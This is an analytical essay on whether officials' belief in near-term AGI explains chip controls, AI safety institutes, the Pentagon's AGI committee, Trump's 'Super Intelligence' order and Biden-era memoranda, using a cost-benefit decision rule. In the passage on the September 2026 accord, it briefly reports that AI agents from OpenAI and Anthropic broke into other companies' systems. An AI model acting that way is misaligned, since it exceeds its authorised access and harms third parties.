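# Government measures attributed to officials' belief in near-term AGI

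## The measures in question and the test for attributing them to a belief

Since 2022 the United States, Britain and the European Union have adopted policies aimed at the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Between them they have limited exports of computer chips, founded public bodies that test AI models, put legal duties on the companies that build the largest models, and started a national programme of AI-driven science. During the same years many of the people who build AI have predicted that it will soon match or surpass humans at most intellectual work. Some observers conclude that governments acted because officials came to share that prediction. Others point to motives that don't depend on it, such as rivalry with China or politicians' wish to respond to bad news. The disagreement matters because a policy based on the expectation of very capable AI within a few years is likely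 to weaken when that expectation fades, or when officials who never held it take office, while a policy with other reasons behind it should survive.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do almost any cognitive task that a human can do, but officials use the term loosely. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, says AGI is commonly understood as AI that could automate most of the job functions that now require human thinking. That definition is based more on economic use than on ability. Congress put the term into the annual defence law of December 2025 without defining it, though Kraus notes that an earlier draft defined it by the potential "to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Two officials who both expect "AGI by 2030" may therefore expect different things.

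"Superintelligence" is now even harder to interpret. It typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. But in September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". The new term incorporates the existing statutory definition of AI, according to the law firm Wiley (2026) in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*. That definition is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. It covers even a spam filter, so an American official's use of the phrase since the order is not in itself a forecast.

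Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. A system that automated most scientific research but could not run a household might be transformative without being general. Officials use this term more loosely too. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on a national-security memorandum, calls AI one of "the most transformative technologies for national security in American history", a description that would also fit radar. Trump has gone further and said that AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, but that claim is about scale and includes no date.

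A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. "Near-term" means within about five years of the decision in question, so by about 2027 for a 2022 measure and by about 2031 for a 2026 one. A timeline is better thought of as a probability distribution over years than as a single year. Someone whose best guess is 2040 may still think there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive by 2030, and for many decisions that chance matters more than the best guess.

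A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Legislators who want to single out the most powerful models often use a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The AI Act's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take more than 300 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips would take less than twelve days.

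Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for such thresholds on the grounds that compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, and is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. The European Commission's science service later published an outside study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, on how the idea should work under the AI Act. A regulator can apply a compute threshold before anyone knows what a model can do. In June 2026, the Trump administration instead chose a threshold based on measured skill. Its order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines a "covered frontier model" as one that passes a threshold of skill at cyber operations, which the director of the National Security Agency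 sets with the help of classified tests. The choice of threshold bears on the question of belief because a government that regulates by measured skill does not need to forecast anything.

### The measures

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States each founded one in 2023. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The dates in the table show when each measure was adopted, signed or announced, except for the EU AI Act, which is listed under the month it entered into force.

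| Date | Measure | Content |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US chip export controls | Limits on sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| November 2023 | British and American AI safety institutes | Public bodies for testing advanced models |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act, general-purpose rules (applicable from August 2025) | Duties on developers of general-purpose models, heavier for the most powerful |
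| October 2024 | US national-security memorandum NSM-25 | Directive on the use and protection of advanced AI in defence and intelligence |
| September and December 2025 | Frontier-model laws in California and New York | Duties on large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission, executive order 14363 | Department of Energy platform of computing, data and models for science |
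| December 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, section 1535 of the defence law | Pentagon committee on systems up to and including AGI |
| June 2026 | Executive order 14409 | Cyber-defence measures and voluntary government access to some frontier models before wider release |
| June 2026 | National-security memorandum replacing NSM-25 | Faster adoption of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies |
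| September 2026 | Executive order 14434 | "Super Intelligence" as the federal term for AI |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary promises by six companies of internal controls and outside audits |

### Stated premises and decisive beliefs

A stated premise is a reason that a law, an order or an official gives for a measure. A belief is decisive if, without it, the government would not have adopted the measure at that time and in that form. Either can occur without the other.

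In the order published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump justified the mission by citing a race for global technology dominance, faster scientific discovery, national security, energy, worker productivity and a better return on public research money. He compared the effort with the Manhattan Project but did not mention AGI. The officials behind the order may still have expected AGI within years and left the term out because the document had to please many readers. By contrast, Congress gave the Pentagon committee the task of preparing for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", which makes AGI a stated premise of the law, listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). But legislators who doubted that AGI was close could still have voted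 for a planning committee on advanced AI.

Calling a belief decisive is a claim about what would have happened if officials had expected AGI much later or not at all. Without a given measure, something else would usually have been in place. According to the accounting firm EY, CAISI had already reached voluntary agreements with several leading developers four weeks before the order of June 2026, giving it access to their models before release. Some of that access would have existed even if Trump had never signed the order, so only what the order added needs explaining.

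A belief can affect whether, when and in what form a government adopts a measure, but each of these can have a separate cause, as the June order shows. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", and other figures in the technology industry, and said he disliked "certain aspects". An earlier draft requested 90 days of access to companies' models before publication, and the signed order requested about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). If the reports of the calls are right, industry pressure delayed the order and probably changed its terms, but it cannot explain why the administration wanted an order.

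### A decision rule

The logic is easiest to see with a single official who decides alone. Let C be the cost of a measure, counting money, political effort and whatever harm it does. Let O be its benefit whatever happens with AGI, and B the extra benefit if AGI comes soon. Let p be the probability that the official gives to AGI coming soon. The official collects O in every case and B only with probability p, so the measure is worth adopting when

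O + pB > C, which is the same as p > (C − O) / B.

The second form gives the lowest level of belief at which the official acts. If O is larger than C, that level is below zero, so the official adopts the measure even at p = 0. Belief can therefore determine whether the official adopts the measure only where O is below C. If C is larger than O and B together, the official does not adopt it even at p = 1.

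Suppose C = 10 and B = 40. With O = 4, the official adopts the measure only if p exceeds 6/40, or 0.15. An official who puts the chance of early AGI at 30% expects a benefit of 16 and adopts it, while a colleague at 5% expects 6 and declines. With O = 12, both adopt the measure, and so would someone who thought AGI impossible. The first official might give sincere speeches about AGI in either case, but the speeches would indicate the reason for adoption only where O = 4.

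Belief was not necessarily decisive wherever O was below C. In the case with O = 4, an official whose estimate falls from 30% to 20% still supports the measure, because 20% is above the threshold. "Longer timelines" has to mean timelines long enough to push p below the threshold, and for a low-cost measure they may have to be very long. At a cost of 5, the official acts on any p above 0.025, while at a cost of 30, p must exceed 0.65. A legislator who supports a committee because AGI might come has therefore revealed much less about his or her expectations than one who accepts a large economic loss for the same reason.

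The value of O differs between measures and changes over time. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, urges the American government to prepare for advanced AI by hiring technical staff, simplifying procurement and modernising its data systems. Much of the argument concerns dangers from AI far more capable than today's, but Vaintrob also expects gains in everyday efficiency, and a sceptic about AGI could support all three steps for that reason alone. New AI capabilities can raise O. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) links the June order to software vulnerabilities that Anthropic's model Mythos had revealed. If such a demonstration raised the everyday benefit of a cyber-defence measure from 4 to 12, officials who don't believe in near-term AGI would have reason to back a measure that only believers would have backed a year earlier.

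The rule covers only adoption. Belief can still affect timing where O exceeds C, because officials have limited time and take up the most valuable items first. With C = 10, O = 12 and B = 40, the measure is worth 2 to a complete sceptic, who will put it behind another item worth 5. Anyone with p above 0.075 will put it ahead. Vaintrob gives a more concrete reason for believers to hurry: agencies need time to train staff and update complex systems, so they have to start before the emergency arrives. But speed alone is weak evidence that officials expected near-term AGI, because a crisis can also make governments hastily adopt measures they had neglected, as Vaintrob warns.

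Belief can affect a measure's form in much the same way. If the measure just described is the light version and a strict version has C = 30, O = 15 and B = 100, the light version is worth 2 + 40p and the strict one 100p − 15. The official then prefers the strict version only when p exceeds about 0.28. A law may therefore be certain to pass whatever officials believe, even though its toughest clauses depend entirely on their belief.

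### Where the rule misleads

A government is a coalition, so it has no single p. An anonymous commenter on *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, argued that a government is too large and diffuse to "know" anything complicated, although particular people, teams and perhaps agencies inside it may. This makes it harder to attribute a measure to a belief, because the answer can depend on how the government makes decisions. Suppose a measure with C = 10 needs two signatures. The first official sees O = 4 and B = 40, puts p at 0.3, and signs because of AGI. The second thinks AGI is a fantasy but signs because he values the measure at 13 as a way to stay ahead of China. Belief in near-term AGI was decisive, even though half the coalition rejected it, because the first official would not have signed without it. If either signature were enough, neither official's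 reason would be decisive, because the other's signature would have been sufficient.

People can also misapply the rule by inferring beliefs directly from actions. Another commenter in the same discussion argued that the American government cannot believe AGI is near, because if it did it would nationalise or ban the work of the leading laboratories. That inference holds only if officials put the same values on B and C as the commenter does. An official might give AGI a 30% chance by 2030 and still reject nationalisation as ruinous or unworkable. B can even be negative. Someone who expects AGI soon, and fears above all that a rival country will reach it first, has a reason to oppose any safety rule that slows domestic companies.

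Finally, the numbers depend on one another in practice. An official who wants a bigger budget or a tougher line on China has an incentive to argue for a high p, and may come to believe it. In that case the belief is sincere, but the official would have backed the measure without it.

### Rival explanations

Six factors other than belief in near-term AGI could explain the measures: competition with China, capabilities models have already shown, incidents, industrial policy, company lobbying and ordinary politics. Most of these explanations amount to O being high or C being low.

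Competition with China is the broadest alternative explanation. Kraus describes the defence law of December 2025 as part of a growing trend towards separating American technology from China's. Besides creating the AGI committee, Congress barred applications and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek from intelligence and defence systems, and gave the Treasury firmer authority to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors. An official could support those measures without expecting AGI. But competition is hard to separate from belief as an explanation, because an official who does expect AGI has more reason to want to be ahead when it arrives. Industrial policy is another explanation, and it overlaps with competition. A government may build computing centres and fund AI research for growth, energy or jobs, and Trump gave such reasons for the Genesis Mission.

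Several of the remaining explanations apply to the accord that Trump and the heads of AI companies reached on 29 September 2026. Basu presents it as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and 73% of respondents in a September poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Local opposition to data centres was also becoming a problem for Republicans before the midterm elections of 3 November. AI executives and investors had been among the largest individual donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million. The donations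 show that the people a stricter policy would have burdened were well placed to argue against it, though they do not prove that anyone bought the accord's gentle terms.

New administrations often undo their predecessors' work as part of ordinary politics. When Trump replaced NSM-25 in June 2026, the White House complained that the Biden administration's document had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single vendors. A president could make both complaints whatever he thought about the arrival of AGI.

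Officials rarely write down anything like O, B, C and p, so the evidence is indirect. Legal texts give the stated premises of a measure. Testimony from officials and surveys of their views are evidence about p. The founding histories of institutions and the drafting histories of laws show who pushed for a measure and what they were reacting to. Programmes older than the current forecasts give some idea of how large O already was. Changes of government come closest to an experiment, because officials with different expectations inherit the same measures, though their politics differ too. The responses to demonstrated capabilities in 2026 show how far a government will go without relying on a forecast.

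## Laws and orders that name AGI or superintelligence

A legal text is good evidence of what its drafters were willing to put on record, but it can't establish why they supported it or whether the same majority would have passed a similar law that didn't mention AGI. Some features of the text do narrow the possibilities. A definition specifies what a term covers, and a deadline roughly indicates how urgent the drafters thought the matter was. If an earlier draft survives, comparing it with the final text can show which wording they were willing to give up.

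Among the American measures, section 1535 of the defence law of December 2025 and Trump's renaming order of September 2026 refer most openly to AGI or superintelligence. The order uses the more dramatic term, but it is much weaker evidence of when anyone expects such systems to arrive.

### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

Congress sets defence policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Section 1535 of the act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other members include the second-in-command of each armed service, several under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

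The copy of the section in AGORA lists six duties for the committee. The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems at or near AGI. It must also analyse where the technologies that could enable AGI are heading "across multiple time horizons". Congress listed frontier models, AI agents, new chip designs and cognitive science among those technologies. Two other duties are to assess how adversaries' use of AI may develop, including any pursuit of AGI, and to prepare defences against hostile uses of AI.

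The committee's other two duties don't mention AGI. It must study how building "advanced or general purpose" AI into the Pentagon's networks affects military operations, and write a strategy for adopting such AI that covers money, staff, infrastructure, the role of human judgment and commanders' ability to override a system. The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The section expires on 31 December 2027.

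The law does not commit Congress to a date for AGI, or even to the view that AGI will arrive. Congress also left the term undefined, so DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* borrowed a definition from IBM: AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task". The omission has little legal effect, because a system qualifying as AGI would not trigger any duty or funding. But it makes a forecast harder to infer from the law, because members with very different ideas of AGI could vote for the same words.

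### What changed from Senator Rounds's bill

The section is almost certainly based on a bill that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced on 31 July 2025. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), has the same co-chairs, members and dates for the committee's creation, report and expiry. Its subject was narrower, because Rounds called the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee and all five of its duties were about AGI.

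| Subject | S. 2604, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Technology to study | Current trajectory of technologies that "would support achievement of" AGI | Forecast trajectory, over several time horizons, of technologies that "could enable" AGI |
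| Adversaries | Their trajectory towards the goal of AGI | Their possible uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Strategy | Adoption of AGI, with funding tools such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees | "Risk-informed" adoption, governance and oversight of advanced or general-purpose AI |
| Policy for systems beyond today's | No such duty | New duty, covering systems up to and including AGI |
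| Meetings | No minimum | At least once every three months |

Most of these changes widened the committee's subject from AGI alone to AI more broadly, with AGI as the most extreme case it has to consider. In the decision rule, they raised O, the measure's benefit whatever happens with AGI. A member of Congress who thought AGI was a fantasy had almost no reason to want Rounds's committee, but could support the final version for its work on human override or on general-purpose AI in military networks.

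The two texts alone don't show why the House and Senate negotiators preferred the broader version. The negotiators may have doubted that AGI was coming, disliked a contested word in the name of a Pentagon body, or wanted a committee that would be useful however the forecasts turned out. Someone who puts a 30% chance on AGI by 2030 also has to plan for the other 70%, so the broader wording is poor evidence that belief in AGI was weak. The negotiators' decision to keep the term at all is more telling. It still appears in four of the six duties, and in three of those it follows the word "including". They could have removed it from those three without changing anything else, which suggests that at least some of them wanted it there.

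The legislative calendar left the Pentagon only fifteen weeks to meet the law's deadline of 1 April 2026. Rounds had chosen that date in July, when it was eight months away, and the negotiators kept it in the law enacted in mid-December. The short deadline is therefore weaker evidence of haste than it seems.

### What the committee has done

It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon met the deadline. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, reported that as of 30 June 2026 no public material indicated whether the committee existed or had met. No account of a meeting seems to have become public since. Congress did not require the department to announce either step, so the lack of information does not prove neglect. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on the plans for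 the committee, and suggested that it look at competition with China. Unless the Pentagon releases information earlier, the report due on 31 January 2027 will be the first real evidence of how seriously it took the task.

Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget, and Basumallik and colleagues estimate that it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. They worry that its very senior members will delegate the work to subordinates, who would write something that satisfies Congress and put off the hard disagreements. The Pentagon has used such committees to make progress on software modernisation and autonomous systems. They add that other committees have served more as a signal from Congress than as a start to serious work.

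A long delay in convening the group would be evidence about the Pentagon's leaders more than about the legislators who wrote the section. Leaders who expected AGI within five years would have a strong reason to convene a group with this membership, though they might prefer to plan in another forum or in secret.

### Would Congress have created it anyway?

It is hard to infer much belief in near-term AGI from the committee's existence, because the committee costs so little. Suppose B = 40, as in the earlier examples, and a committee without a budget has a cost of C = 1. Even if its work were useful only if AGI came soon, creating it would be justified at any probability of near-term AGI above 1/40, or 2.5%, which even someone with a long timeline could accept. O is also probably above zero, because two of the committee's duties concern advanced AI in general. If O is above 1, even a complete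 sceptic should agree to the committee.

The way Congress passed section 1535 weakens the inference further. Basumallik and colleagues describe the NDAA as one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year, and the act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI alone. Members voted on the whole act, and those who supported it may never have read section 1535. Therefore, only the beliefs of Rounds and the few people who negotiated the final text could have been decisive.

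If everyone involved had thought AGI was half a century away, Congress would probably not have ordered the Pentagon to track rivals' pursuit of it, and Rounds would hardly have named a committee after it. Congress would still likely have created some Pentagon body on future AI, because it often asks the department to study new technology and its members were worried about China. The belief that AGI was at least worth planning for probably determined the form of section 1535, but probably not whether some kind of committee was created.

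That belief is weaker than an expectation that AGI will arrive within five years. The best textual evidence for the stronger belief is the timetable. Few people would demand a report from officials this senior within ten months about a technology they expected in 2060. The committee on AGI also ends at least two years before two other bodies in the same act. A team assessing the AI models that the Pentagon already uses has until the end of 2030, and a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can experiment with AI, lasts until the start of 2030.

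The difference may simply reflect the two bodies' workloads. The assessment team has to examine the Pentagon's major AI systems by January 2028 and then has further work to do, while the steering committee mainly has to write a report for Congress. The committee's expiry date also does not match a near-term forecast well. For a law passed in December 2025, "near-term" means by about the end of 2030, and the committee will not exist for the last three of those five years. A legislator who was confident that AGI would arrive in 2029 should have wanted the committee to last until then. The timetable is consistent with people wanting a quick first look at a possibility they took seriously, and some of them may have expected AGI soon.

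### The order on "Super Intelligence"

Trump signed the order that the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September 2026. On the same day technology executives signed a separate accord with him, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Executive agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump also declared that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the older terms in any applicable setting, according to the text that Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes. Agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts and grants. The immediate change is linguistic, in the words of the lawyer Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

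Trump's stated premise for the order, which Giella quotes at length, is that current frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and increasingly represent a new era as they improve. The claim is about existing systems, which he expects to improve gradually. He gives no date and no test for distinguishing a superintelligent system from any other.

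Trump's order uses "superintelligence" for everything covered by the broad definition of AI already in federal law, 15 U.S.C. § 9401. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress enacted that definition as part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which dates from 1 January 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. The term therefore doesn't express a forecast, because the definition requires nothing beyond today's technology.

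The reported reasons for the name also have little to do with AGI timelines, and Trump could have had them even if he thought machines would never match a human scientist. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the name to a speech at the UN General Assembly about a week earlier, in which Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". More than 50,000 voted, and 65% preferred "super". Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development.

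Trump's later remarks fit that reading. In an interview broadcast on 8 November, he said he calls the technology SI because "it really is super intelligence", according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a dated log of the change. On 4 December he said that it is "not artificial, it's super". Both remarks loosely describe existing technology as superintelligent, so neither is a prediction about when machines will surpass people at almost everything.

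White House staff have also applied the term retroactively. Their fact sheet on the order mentions the previous administration's "SI policies", as Inside the Suits noted, although Biden's officials never called them that. A count of references to superintelligence in federal documents will therefore show a sharp rise after September 2026, but the rise is not evidence that officials' expectations have changed. For example, in November 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) described the mission as an effort to use "artificial intelligence (AI)" in research. A year later, the Department of Energy announced awards under the same programme to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science".

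### How agencies have complied

Giella found in early December that officials had mostly complied, though they still use "AI" alongside "Super Intelligence". Six of the twelve project descriptions in the Department of Energy's announcement still contain "AI". The State Department calls Pax Silica, its initiative on the AI supply chain, a flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times further down the page. Even at the White House, the change took several weeks. Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on the government's AI.gov site on 2 October. By 29 October the site was titled SI.gov and no longer used "AI".

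The Pentagon has renamed the office of its chief digital and AI officer the "Super Intelligence Office". The officer is one of the members Congress named to the steering committee on AGI. The department said that the office's mission and existing programmes continue as before, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate.

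Outside the executive branch, the old meaning of "superintelligence" is still in use. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models that have reached or are close to "the high bar of super intelligence". When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence in the same week, he presumably did not mean a ban on every system that the president's order covers. Lieu's or Sanders's use of the word may reflect what he expects from the technology, but its use in a federal agency's press release is almost no evidence of what officials there expect.

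### The missing definition

Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose legislation that would define Super Intelligence in federal law. Accounts differ on whether the draft goes to Trump first or straight to Congress. The deadline was 28 November, and by early December there was no public report that Kratsios had submitted anything. On 6 December, Giella still described the borrowed definition as the one in force.

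The law firm Wiley expects the proposal to build on Kratsios's 23 September speech to the UN Security Council. He spoke of economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation. None of these themes depends on AGI being near. If the draft moves the current definition of AI under a new heading, Congress could rename the subject of its research and standards laws without taking a position on whether AGI is near. If the draft instead defines the new term to cover only systems beyond human ability, Congress would have to decide whether such systems were close enough to need a law.

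## What Biden administration officials said about their own decisions

In December 2024, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed Ben Buchanan, President Joe Biden's special adviser on AI. Allen pointed out that an agency has to state the justifications its legal powers require, but not every reason its officials had in mind. He then asked whether Buchanan had been thinking about increasingly general AI models in October 2022, when the administration restricted chip sales to China. CSIS published the transcript as *International AI Policy* (2024).

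Officials' testimony about their own decisions has weaknesses. While in office, they have to think about allies, companies and elections, and may avoid a term as contentious as AGI. After they leave, they can speak more freely, but they have a record to defend and know how events turned out. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the 2022 chip controls, so officials explaining those controls now may remember having more foresight than they did.

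A new employer can also influence what a former official says. Buchanan named Tarun Chhabra as one of the people who developed the case for the 2022 controls. Chhabra later spoke for Anthropic in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* and defended export controls on the grounds that "hardware is our advantage for the next several years". He may have thought the same in 2022, but Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back.

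Statements that Biden officials made before leaving office on 20 January 2025 are good evidence of how they justified their measures at the time. They said more about their forecasts after leaving, but it is harder to know when they formed those forecasts. One official also cannot speak for the others. Buchanan told Allen that he would let his colleagues say for themselves what they had been thinking in 2022.

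### The national-security memorandum of October 2024

Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October 2024, a year after his executive order on AI called for it. It has a public text, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and a classified annex. The table lists the memorandum's main orders, with deadlines counted from the day of signing.

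| Subject | Order | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Defence and intelligence officials form a working group on buying AI, then recommend changes to procurement rules | 30 and 210 days |
| Espionage | White House and intelligence staff revise intelligence priorities to cover foreign threats to the American AI industry | 90 days |
| Chip supply | Intelligence officials identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the likeliest ways to disrupt them | 180 days |
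| Power | The White House chief of staff's office speeds up permits for data centres, clean power plants and transmission lines | None |
| Voluntary testing | The AI Safety Institute seeks to test at least two frontier models before their release | 180 days |
| Classified testing | The National Security Agency develops tests of models' cyber skills, and the Department of Energy tests of nuclear risks | 120 days |

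Biden justified these orders by writing that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating". He listed these forces as better algorithms, more efficient hardware, rising investment and larger sets of training data. He added that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose", but he gave no date and did not mention AGI in his statement of policy. His main warning was that the United States would lose ground to "strategic competitors" if it was slow to use AI.

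Biden set these seemingly urgent deadlines with 88 days left in office, so even the 90-day tasks fell due two days after his term ended. Little was due before then except the creation of coordinating groups. He also required annual progress reports for at least five years. The schedule is consistent with Biden wanting to commit his successor to a programme, whatever he thought about when AGI would arrive.

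Most of the orders would be useful under any timeline. In the decision rule, they had a high O and a low C. Intelligence agencies could already use AI to sort satellite images, and a chip supply that a foreign government can disrupt is a problem even if models stop improving. The case for some of the testing depends more on a forecast of AI progress. Biden asked the AI Safety Institute to check whether models could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, and whether they could automate the development of other dangerous models. An official who expected AI to stagnate would have had little reason to assign scarce experts to the second question. But the tests were voluntary and cheap, so someone who gave rapid progress a 10% chance could also have supported them.

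### Sullivan's launch speech

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University on the day Biden signed it. He said AI differed from earlier technologies in its speed, the uncertainty about where it was going, and the leading role of private companies in its development. His example of speed was protein folding. Scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins by 2018, and by 2022 Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions.

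Sullivan was more careful about the future, describing a spectrum of expert opinion he had heard in four years of meetings with scientists, company heads and advocates. At one end were people who expected capabilities to keep growing exponentially and thought this could happen fast, "well within this decade". If they were right, he said, the country could be on the cusp of one of the most significant technological shifts in history. At the other end were people who thought AI had reached a plateau or soon would, or at least that progress would slow considerably. They still expected AI to matter, but thought the important work would be applying existing capabilities.

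Sullivan didn't endorse either view. He said his job was to make the government "ready for every scenario along the spectrum", and he named 2025, 2027 and 2030 as dates to prepare for. This implies that he gave fast progress some weight, but it doesn't show how much, and the decision rule depends on that.

Much of Sullivan's argument for urgency would hold even if AI progress levelled off. He warned that America could have the best models and still lose its military advantage if rivals put theirs to use faster. That danger is arguably greater if progress slows, because rivals then have time to copy the leading models and countries differ mainly in how well they use them. His remarks on electricity depend more on continued growth in AI. He said the country would risk falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years, which would be hard to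 justify for the AI models of 2024 alone.

Sullivan gave a similar account ten months later, when he had been out of office for seven months, in *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He called transformative AI within a couple of years a "distinct possibility" on which policy had to be based, and said he had taken it very seriously as national security adviser. But he did not consider it certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. He had much less reason to be diplomatic by then, so the consistency makes his account more credible and suggests that the spectrum in his speech was his real view, not a polite way of hiding a confident forecast.

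### What Buchanan said before and after leaving office

Buchanan changed his emphasis much more. In the CSIS interview of 9 December 2024, he said that NSM-25 was about a shift within AI from systems that do one task to general-purpose models. He made this point "without getting into the AGI discussion", and said that the new models had great value for national security "even if they're not general intelligence". His defence of the memorandum therefore did not depend on AGI arriving.

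Less than three months later, he told the journalist Ezra Klein, in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), that he expected extraordinarily capable systems within a couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency". He disliked the term AGI and wasn't sure that AI would match people at almost every cognitive task within about four years, but he expected "something like that". He said the Biden team had been "building a foundation for something that is coming" after its time in office.

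The two interviews are compatible, because in December Buchanan declined to discuss AGI but didn't deny that it was near. He may have felt freer to talk in March, and he may also have shortened his timeline in between. A supporter of the administration's chip policy told Time that OpenAI's new o3 model had led many people in Washington and Silicon Valley to expect AGI sooner. But Buchanan told Klein that the trend lines had looked very clear to him while he was in the White House, which suggests that he already held much the same view in office, though he didn't say in which year he formed it.

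The administration did very little about jobs. Klein asked what the White House had planned for workers who might lose theirs to AI. Buchanan answered that officials had consulted economists in 2023 and 2024, but that any serious response would need Congress, so the work had been more "an intellectual exercise than it was a policy exercise". If AGI was a few years away, its effects on employment were among the most important things to prepare for. But the case for urgent action on jobs rested largely on that forecast, and the administration acted mainly where rivalry with China or some present danger gave it another reason to act.

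The decision rule allows a more charitable interpretation. Without votes in Congress, a labour programme was too difficult politically, and even an official certain of AGI might have put the effort elsewhere. The administration did ask something of companies where action was easy. Buchanan said that the closest it came to regulation was requiring the leading developers to share the results of their safety tests. Some chief executives said this took one day of an employee's work, so the requirement is also weak evidence of how strongly officials believed in AGI.

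### The chip export controls of October 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the controls in stages between 7 and 21 October 2022. Companies needed a licence to export advanced computing chips, or computers containing them, to China, and the bureau said it would refuse most applications by default. It also restricted chipmaking equipment, components for Chinese supercomputers, and the help that Americans could give to China's most advanced chip factories.

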